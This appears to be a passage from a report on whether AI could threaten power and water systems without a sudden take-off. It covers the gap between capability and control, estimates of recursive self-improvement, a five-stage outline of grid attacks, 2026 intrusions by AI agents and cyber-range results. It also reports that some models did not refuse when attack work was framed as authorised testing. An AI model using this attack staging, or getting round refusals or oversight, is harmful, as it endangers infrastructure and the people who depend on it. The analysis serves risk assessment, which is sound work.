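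In that example, dependence makes a decision more expensive but not impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that people could lose control through gradual delegation, without any acute disaster. But they add that delegation alone does not establish such a loss, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way to restore human control. So the gradual story needs no sudden jump, but it assumes that people will keep giving up control and be unable to take it back.

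A build-up can also end violently. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a risk "decisive" if it is an abrupt, large-scale event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, such as an attack by a superintelligence. She calls a risk "accumulative" if a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. A decisive risk comes from a single AI system whose effects spread almost everywhere, while an accumulative risk comes from many systems that each disturb some part of the economy, politics or the military, with the disturbances making one another worse.

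Kasirzadeh's example is a story set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda and fake evidence have made public discussion nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them for increasingly sophisticated attacks on infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable. Because people no longer trust what they read or hear, governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh presents this as a thought experiment and does not estimate its probability.

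The story does not require an AI to improve itself or gain ability suddenly, so it is an alternative to FOOM. But it still depends on a dramatic event. In her general account, a modest disturbance could set off the collapse once society is fragile enough, but in the example the disturbance is an attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. The two sides disagree about whether AI could carry out such an attack without a jump in ability, and the earlier build-up of distrust and unemployment does not settle that. The build-up does explain why the consequences would be so much worse.

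Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which quickly spread from one region and disrupted economies worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can become global, but societies kept functioning, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. A collapse with no recovery would be worse than a catastrophe as this report uses the word. It would also differ from a takeover, because it could leave no human or AI in control. Kasirzadeh mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis that concerns catastrophic risk, and that version is much easier to defend for infrastructure.

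Accumulation matters for infrastructure because it can lower the ability an attacker needs. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways failures spread. Several services may share a weakness, so that the same conditions disable all of them, or the failure of one service may cause another to fail. Suppose a hundred water utilities each use their own software. An attacker would have to find about a hundred weaknesses to stop them all. If the utilities later buy the same automated controller from one supplier, a single weakness may be enough, even if the attacker has become no more intelligent.

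### The gap between capability and control

Suppose now that defences do improve, but more slowly than the systems they have to control. Sienicki and Sienicki call the difference the *capability–control gap* and write it as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

C_AI stands for the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. By definition, G increases if C_AI grows faster than C_control, whether C_AI grows smoothly or in jumps.

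A hypothetical example shows how defenders can lose a tenfold lead in under two years, even with constant growth rates and no sudden jump. Suppose the strength of the attacks that AI systems can carry out starts at 1 and multiplies by 8 each year, while the strength of the attacks that defenders can stop starts at 10 and doubles each year. After t years, the two have reached 8^t and 10 × 2^t. They are equal when 4^t = 10, so t = ln 10 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.66 years, or about 20 months.

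| Month | Attack | Defence | Defence minus attack | Defence divided by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 12 | 8 | 20 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| 24 | 64 | 40 | −24 | 0.6 |

If attack and defence both grew eightfold a year, or both doubled, they would never cross, and defence would stay ten times as strong as attack. The crossing therefore depends on the difference between the two rates, and rapid progress in AI is not enough to cause it. Starting a hundred times ahead instead of ten would delay the crossing by only 20 months, to about 40 months. Defenders would gain the same 20 months if defence kept its original head start but grew fourfold a year instead of doubling.

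The simple model in section 1 assumed that defenders always lag by the same delay, so the attackers' lead never grew under steady progress. Here the delay grows. Four months after the crossing, defenders are about eight months behind, and from then on the delay increases by two years every year. The crossing would happen without a sudden jump in attack strength, though a one-off doubling beforehand would bring it forward by six months.

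The example also shows why the choice of measure matters. Defenders seem to pull further ahead for the first ten months if we subtract attack from defence (G with the sign reversed), but they lose ground from the first day if we divide defence by attack. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so they use the formula only to organise the question. Scaling two unrelated scores to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. Sienicki and Sienicki have not measured the growth of either quantity, and they present the widening gap as a consequence of their definitions, not as a finding about real AI systems.

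A widening gap also does not, by itself, prove that control is inadequate. Safeguards may start with enough margin to remain adequate for years while capability grows faster than they do, and a company can delay a release until its safeguards are ready. Conversely, a gap that stays the same or narrows may have been dangerous all along. In the example, attack overtakes defence in month 20, but the scale is invented. A real disaster could come earlier, later or never, depending on who attacks, what they can reach and how quickly operators can restore service.

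Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that neither acceleration nor recursive self-improvement is necessary or sufficient for an existential catastrophe, though they call recursive improvement a possible risk amplifier. Their argument supports this conclusion for loss of control, which can happen while AI progresses at a steady pace. For extinction or permanent disempowerment, it removes one reason to think acceleration is necessary but does not show a complete route to either outcome without it. They acknowledge that an account of such a route would have to explain why every remaining safeguard and chance of recovery fails.

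For infrastructure, they advise assessing each kind of failure separately, because a single score could hide a serious weakness behind improvements elsewhere. Training a water utility's staff to recognise fraudulent emails improves its defences on average, but does not protect a pump controller left open to the internet without a password.

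## Whether a take-off has begun

Later sections describe AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. Those intrusions are evidence that AI can do harm without a take-off only if no take-off was under way at the time.

Whether a take-off has begun depends partly on definitions. Two researchers explain in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that some people apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any AI help with AI research. Others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without human help. By the loosest definition, the process began years ago. The blog Noahpinion refers to the time "since we entered the intelligence explosion", while remarking that not much has changed.

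A more useful test for infrastructure is what *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI makes AI progress accelerate even if the number of human researchers, the computing power for training and every other outside input stay the same. Fast progress does not qualify if it comes only from companies hiring more people and buying more chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction. In its simplest model, a more productive laboratory advances faster, but its self-improvement loop is no closer to amplifying itself.

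### How a loop speeds up or fades

Better AI software lets the same computers do more research, because they can run more or faster copies of the AI researcher. But the easiest improvements have already been made, so the next one takes more work. A number called r measures how these two effects compare. It is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the research done so far. Quality here means efficiency, or how much AI work a given set of computers can do.

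Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of computers stays fixed.

1. To double software quality, the AI researchers must multiply the cumulative input by 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling of quality therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the AI researchers get through twice as much work per day.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

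Each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last if r is 1.2, and about 1.35 times as long if r is 0.7. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 1.2, the seventh takes three months, and ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take a little over three years. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months, so ten take five years. If r is 0.7, ten take nearly 27 years.

In all three cases, AI does all the research on its own successors. When r is 0.7, progress still slows down, although I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from this.

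With r at 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 55 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains why a real loop is unlikely to do this. Training a new model, running experiments and making chips all take time, so each trip round the loop does too. If the trip cannot get shorter than some minimum, ability cannot become infinite by any date, though it can still grow faster than exponentially if each round brings a large enough gain. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI took over the work and shortened the loop, settle into a very fast exponential once the loop could get no shorter, and finally level off. (He uses r for a different exponent, but the dividing line is 1 for both.) He also warns that research could be dangerous without exploding. If AI made it ten times as fast, the world would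 get a decade of progress every year.

### Estimates of r

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r, which they call the return to R&D, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In the estimate they use, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. Research staff and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. So r is about ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1, which is on the dividing line.

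They call their calibration very rough and list several other estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency. The table keeps their figure for research effort and shows the r each estimate would imply. Pretraining is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

| What became more efficient | Gain per year | Implied r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last |
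|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 3.3 times |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 1.15 times |
| Pretraining, the estimate they use | 3 times | 1.0 | the same |
| The whole process, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.92 times |
| The whole process, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 0.70 times |

The rows cover different parts of the work, so one figure for effort can't be right for all of them. Effort is also hard to measure from outside. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing power the companies use to run AI systems that do research. If that computing power has made total effort grow faster than threefold, r is lower in every row. The published figures are therefore consistent with both a loop that fades quickly and one that accelerates sharply.

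### Reasons to expect the loop to fade

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives five reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. The first is that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. The second is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold.

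The estimates of r already allow for this effect. Even with r at 1.2, each doubling needs nearly 1.8 times as much research as the last, and the loop accelerates only because the AI researchers become twice as fast. Falling productivity stops an explosion only if the decline is fast enough. Thorstad's more serious point is that a growth rate at one moment does not show that the rate will last. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

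Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already has such a bottleneck. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now generates so much code that human review has become the constraint.

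Experiments may be a harder bottleneck to remove, since they need computing power as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on the final training of models, with the rest going to experiments. A million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computing power. Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they improve a model's abilities. In an extreme version of this idea, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is ability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computing power. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Nobody knows how close reality is to this extreme, and an attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power was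 inconclusive.

Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits, such as the heat a chip can withstand. His fifth is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. Ord's paper shows a weakness in the fifth argument. Elo, the usual chess rating, is a logarithmic measure of the odds of winning, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially when measured by those odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

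Bottlenecks can also loosen. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the effect of AI on the rest of the economy, which pays for more chips and research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to a mathematical singularity within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The result depends on full automation of software research, which no company had achieved by October 2026.

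Thorstad's objections are strongest against growth through many orders of magnitude. He accepts that the shortage of ideas may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". That much progress might be enough for an attack on a water company.

### What the 2026 measurements counted

The clearest change in 2026 was in how much AI researchers used AI. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a chart from an OpenAI report showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents at the company rose from almost nothing in February to about 600 dollars in late August. He guesses that the steepest rise came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures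 measure what goes into research, so they don't show how much of the agents' work was useful.

Output is harder to measure. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since an agent can write ten lines where a person would write three. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April, against 50% for the company's 2025 models. This comparison is more relevant, but it covers individual choices and not whole projects.

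In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index depends on Claude's judgement of who led the work. The company also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

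OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, a security news site, reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. In his essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published the same month, the writer Ramez Naam interpreted the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Researchers could be using far more AI even if the AI has not become much better at the hardest part of their work.

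Task time horizons have risen much faster. METR defines an AI system's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. In METR's figures from January 2026, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR lowered the recent values by up to 20% in March, and later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. METR then ran out of long enough tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, quotes METR's finding that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure.

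Time horizons grew faster after 2023, but companies were also adding staff and chips, so the trend does not show what caused the acceleration. Ord doubts that time horizons are the right measure. A system with an infinite time horizon would make no mistakes on the kinds of computer task in METR's tests, but might still be bad at learning something new.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that the research institute Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, shows no sharp acceleration. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index thus rose at close to its usual rate while OpenAI's researchers went from spending very little on coding agents to spending hundreds of dollars a day on them.

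### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues use this index to test the loop. The simple model with r assumes that AI does all the research, so doubling efficiency doubles the research. In reality AI only helps, so the loop depends on how much extra research a better model produces.

Judging by past models, doubling training efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double the research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

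Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 Anthropic model that scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would increase research effort by only about half, but the loop requires it to double. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

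They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, which strengthens their conclusion. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points is only about 4% per point. But the result is sensitive to r. With r at 2.1, the highest value in the table above, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. Of the two figures, only the fourfold one would then put the loop above the threshold.

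Averaging over 16 points also hides the trend. If most of the gain came from the latest models, the current figure is higher than 9%. In the METR note, two of the paper's authors write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". Ord goes further, arguing that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without assuming how the curve continues. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds that the loop can cross the threshold at any level of ability, and that rising difficulty can later push it back below. In an October 2026 paper, Sienicki and Sienicki make the similar theoretical point that the existence of a feedback loop does not determine how fast anything grows.

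### When AI might do the research itself

Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated cluster around 2028, at least among people who work on it. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without people would exist by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to a September report in the Brazilian magazine Exame, a paper by more than twenty researchers mentions tentative extrapolations that put the automation of months-long research projects at around mid-2028. Earlier forecasts of the effect on AI progress were more cautious. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR pilot study gave a 20% chance that progress, measured by effective computing power, would speed up threefold by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding prediction record)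 gave 8%.

Companies that build these systems have an interest in making them sound powerful. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites several doubters. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, pointed to shortages of data and computing power, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage said he was less convinced than many of his colleagues. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that models will become central to AI development, but that friction will grow with every agent a company adds, so progress will look more linear than exponential.

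Research could still be automated quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total research effort of AI systems could grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. At that rate, AI effort worth a tenth of all human research would match it in under nine months. A year later it would be 25 times as large. The calculation assumes that the trends hold and that AI effort can replace human effort. The bottlenecks Thorstad describes give reason to doubt the second assumption.

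Automated AI research might also improve only some abilities. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) questions the common inference that general superintelligence will soon follow the automation of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, in areas such as software and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. Such an acceleration could still endanger infrastructure, because breaking into a computer is a software task and an attacker can usually tell at once whether the attempt has worked.

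According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June paper described three possible futures, in which progress stalls, AI makes companies far more efficient while people keep control of the direction, or AI takes over its own development. Anthropic placed itself in the second and did not claim to have reached full recursive self-improvement. El Louadi (2025) had written the previous November, in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, that nobody had ever observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement. AI did much more of the research over the following year, but by October 2026 no public evidence had overturned that claim.

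AI was therefore already speeding up AI research in 2026, but nobody had measured the effect well or shown that the process could sustain itself. No system had gone from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or months, so the intrusions of that year can count as evidence of what AI does without a fast take-off. Even if later data showed that a take-off had begun in 2026, the intrusions would have come at its very start, with systems far less able than those the FOOM story needs for a takeover.

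## What an attack on power or water systems takes, and how much of it AI can do

If no take-off was under way in 2026, that year's AI systems can show how far ordinary progress gets an attacker. Some parts of an attack are much harder than others. Criminals break into companies' email every day, but nobody has yet kept a whole region without electricity for weeks by hacking alone. By late 2026, AI had become very good at the early parts of such an attack but had almost no track record in the later ones.

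### Five stages and a blackout in Ukraine

Power and water companies usually run two kinds of network. The office network carries email, bills and staff records, as in any firm. The other connects the control systems, and good practice is to keep it well apart from the office. An attacker who starts on the internet and wants to do physical harm therefore has roughly five things to do:

1. Entry: get into the company's office network.
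2. Reaching the control systems: cross from there to the computers that run the equipment.
3. Understanding the physical process: work out which commands would do harm at this particular plant.
4. Causing damage: give those commands, and get past the devices that protect the equipment.
5. Delaying recovery: stop the operators from putting things right.

On 23 December 2015, attackers did a version of all five in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies. It was the first blackout publicly traced to a cyberattack. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) reconstructs the event, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

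The attackers got in easily, by sending deceptive emails to staff in the spring, as ordinary fraudsters do. Reaching the control systems took much longer. They spent at least six months inside the companies' networks before they could log in to the control rooms' software as if they worked there. They then needed to know fairly little about electricity, because they could see the circuit breakers in the software and open each one. At one company this disconnected 30 substations, while operators watched the cursors move on their own screens.

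The attackers worked hard to delay recovery. They wiped computers, disabled the equipment that linked control rooms to substations, and jammed a call centre so that customers could not report the outage. Even so, engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within one to six hours. The control rooms lacked some of their remote controls for months afterwards.

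A state-backed group spent most of a year on an attack that blacked out part of Ukraine for an afternoon and evening. The undelivered electricity came to about 73 megawatt-hours, or 0.015% of what the country used in a day. Even if every affected customer had lost power for the full six hours, the total would have been 1.35 million customer-hours. A blackout that cut off 50 million customers for three weeks, which might count as a catastrophe, would come to about 25 billion customer-hours, nearly 19,000 times as many. This comparison is crude, since harm does not rise in proportion to hours without power (hospital generators last for days, but not for weeks), but it gives a rough idea of the difference in scale.

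### Which stages took rare expertise

The Ukrainian attackers needed only modest knowledge of the grid because they used the operators' own software. But this method broke nothing in the grid itself, and an open breaker is easy to close. Attackers who tried to cause lasting damage have needed far more knowledge, and have often failed anyway.

A year later, on 17 December 2016, attackers hit a single transmission station near Kyiv with software they had written to communicate with grid equipment. The attack cut the city's electricity consumption by roughly a fifth for about an hour. The security firm Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective devices, so that the grid would be damaged when engineers restored power, but that mistakes in their software had prevented this. In 2017, other attackers got into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which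 is meant to shut the plant down before an explosion. They made an error that caused the plant to shut down, and the owners called in investigators, who discovered the intrusion.

The best-known successful attack is Stuxnet, the software that wrecked about a thousand uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran around 2010. Reporters have attributed it to the United States and Israel, and the *New York Times* reported that its makers first tested it on real centrifuges of the same type. Few attackers can get hold of the equipment they want to destroy and practise on it.

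An insider can skip most of this. In 2000 a former contractor released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and rivers in the Australian district of Maroochy. He had helped install the system's radio equipment, so he already knew how the pumps worked and how to reach them. Luuk distinguishes between intelligence, knowledge and control, and the contractor had plenty of knowledge and control and did not need unusual intelligence.

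Breaking into a company's office computers can also cause a shortage if the company responds by shutting down. In May 2021 criminals locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution, although the criminals had not reached its controls. A company in this position can restart as soon as it trusts its systems again.

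Judging by these cases, an attacker needs common skills to get in and patience to reach the control systems, but rare expertise to manipulate the physical process and cause damage that outlasts the attack. Those later stages are therefore the most important to examine when assessing whether AI could cause a catastrophe this way without a fast take-off.

### Entry for less than fifty dollars

On 19 October 2026, Reuters reported that an AI-assisted campaign against more than 100 companies had cost about 5,000 dollars, or less than 50 dollars per company. Agencies in several countries then published warnings in quick succession, with fairly consistent details.

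The FBI's alert of 13 November concerned ARTEX, a freely available program that connects to a language model and carries out an intrusion, from the first survey of a target to the theft of its data. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in about ten sectors, including energy, health care and telecommunications. Some of them went "from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours". Privileged access gives an attacker the rights of an administrator, who can change almost anything on a network. The FBI added that the program lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. According to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026), the FBI's main point about speed was that ARTEX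 greatly shortens the time needed to link one step of an attack to the next.

The FBI listed theft and access as the harms. Attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They also compromised customers of one cloud backup service, which gave them access to more than 2,250 further organisations. The security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese group had used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. Nobody reported that the attackers had accessed a control system in any of these cases, although the FBI's list of sectors includes energy.

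The attackers did not need the best AI. ARTEX works with many models, and the FBI found that the most popular were DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap, fairly capable and did not visibly refuse when users described the work as authorised security testing. Amazon's security researchers saw one group steal passwords to the accounts that companies use to pay for AI models, then use those accounts to search for more passwords, so the victims paid for the AI. If breaking in had required frontier AI, attackers would presumably have bought or stolen access to it, and mostly they did not.

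Italy's incident-response team, CSIRT Italia, issued its own warning on 23 November after seeing campaigns in Italy in which several agents worked in parallel and compromised many systems within a few hours. It did not name any victims. Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme* gives the team's reasons for concern: the agents changed their approach based on what they found, a break-in at one exposed application could spread to the internal network and then to other organisations, and the tools let less organised attackers work on a scale that people alone could hardly manage.

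A day later the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed Switzerland's first cyberattacks involving AI agents. Its advisory, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, said that the attacks had affected companies and critical infrastructure operators in at least two sectors, and that every attack it knew of had compromised the victim's IT systems. Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave figures that Constantin (2026) reported alongside the advisory in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*. Four of the five confirmed attacks had succeeded, although the advisory had implied that all of them had. Three of the five had targeted infrastructure operators, and two of those three had succeeded. Schütz said there had been no major outages.

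Reports disagree about who the three operators were. CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says* lists providers of electricity, water and telecommunications among the targets, citing the Swiss broadcaster SRF. Constantin, who also cites SRF, and cash.ch's *Erste Cyberangriffe auf kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur mit KI-Agenten* mention those sectors only as examples of what Switzerland counts as critical infrastructure. The NCSC has not named the victims, so outsiders cannot confirm that AI agents broke into a Swiss power or water company.

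Four successes in five is also a poor guide to how often such attacks work. The NCSC learns of attacks mainly through reports, and the smaller companies among the five reported theirs voluntarily. Companies can't report failed attempts they never notice, so the true success rate could be much lower.

CISA, the American agency for protecting infrastructure, followed with a warning on 30 November. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organisations. CISA thought the tools had made attacks faster and more numerous without changing the methods of attack or the weaknesses that attackers exploit. This fits the Swiss agency's description, which mentions guessable passwords and flaws that were already public.

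These warnings show AI carrying out the entry stage in the real world, cheaply and at scale, after gradual progress rather than a sudden jump. But entry was already the easiest stage. An attacker who uses AI this way can get into many more systems than before, but still won't know how to carry out the harder stages that follow.

### From the office network to the controls

Inside a network, an attacker has to carry out a long series of steps without losing track. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. A speaker in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* recalled that most evaluations in 2023 graded answers to written questions, and that the institute moved early to automated hacking puzzles. Ranges test more than either, because an AI agent has to find its own way from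 one end of a network to the other.

AISI has published results for two ranges. One simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The other simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. A study described in gentic.news' *AI Agents Show Alarming Progress in Simulated Cyber Attacks, Study Reveals* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both ranges, with budgets of 10 to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). With 10 million tokens, the average on the corporate range rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. No model completed all 32 steps. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged 1 to 1.5 of the seven steps.

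In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the corporate range, in 3 of 10 attempts. By the institute's update of 13 May, Mythos had completed it in 6 of 10. These samples are small. If two equally able models had nine successes between them in ten attempts each, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 37% of the time.

A simple calculation shows why completion can come so abruptly. If each step has the same chance of success, p, and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

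| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing 7 steps | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 48% | 3% |
| 95% | 70% | 19% |
| 98% | 87% | 52% |
| 99% | 93% | 72% |

Completing three attacks in ten requires a success rate of about 96.3% at each step, and completing six in ten requires about 98.4%. So an improvement of two percentage points at each step is enough to double the rate of completed attacks. This model is only approximate, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often try again. But it fits the pattern from section 1, in which ability rises smoothly and the effects appear suddenly. Someone who tracked only completed attacks would have seen none for years and then, within a few weeks, an attacker able to complete them.

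Mythos could not complete the industrial range, called Cooling Tower, in April. AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the part made up of ordinary computers, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In May Mythos became the first model to finish the range, in about 3 of 10 attempts, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. Tech Jacks Solutions had not checked the figures against AISI's own publication.

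These ranges are easier to attack than a real utility in one important respect. AISI noted in April that its ranges had no active defenders and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms. In Ukraine, the attackers had to stay unnoticed for six months. An agent that finishes in hours gives defenders less time to notice it, but its activity may be much easier to detect.

Better tools around a model can matter as much as a better model. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* describes work by researchers at Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University, who connected language models to a framework that organises their actions. The models compromised half of the simulated company networks, each with 25 to 50 computers, in 12 to 70 minutes and for less than a dollar. Weaker models with the framework outperformed stronger models without it. Attackers can therefore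 become more capable without any new model, which is another reason not to assume that the danger depends on a jump in model ability.

The nearest thing to a real-world test came in January 2026, when attackers broke into a municipal water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. The intrusion was part of a campaign against nine government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, which the firm Gambit Security investigated. The attackers used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Claude did most of the technical work. Dragos examined 350 files and other traces from the intrusion and found that the great majority were malicious scripts written by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026).

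The attackers got into the utility's office network but failed to move on to the control systems, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*. The utility's customers seem to have noticed nothing. On this report's scale, it was a contained intrusion.

It is hard to say how reassuring the failure is. One of the models, GPT-4.1, dated from the spring of 2025, and Mythos did not complete the corporate range until about three months after the attempt. A better model might have got further, or the same barrier might have stopped it, because a properly separated control network can stop skilled intruders as well as mediocre ones. We can't tell which from one failure at one utility. Attackers have since entered at least two Swiss infrastructure operators, and neither the NCSC nor its director has mentioned control systems in connection with these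 intrusions.

Some utilities separate their control systems from their office networks better than others, so if utilities are easy to enter, an attacker could make up for a lack of skill by entering many of them. Suppose that at one utility in fifty, anyone on the office network can reach the control system. An attacker who enters a single utility will probably not reach its control system, but one with the same skill who enters a hundred will reach about two. That is enough for an incident in two towns, but it is not much use for blacking out a particular region, because the attacker can't choose which utilities have weak separation.

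### Knowing what the valves do

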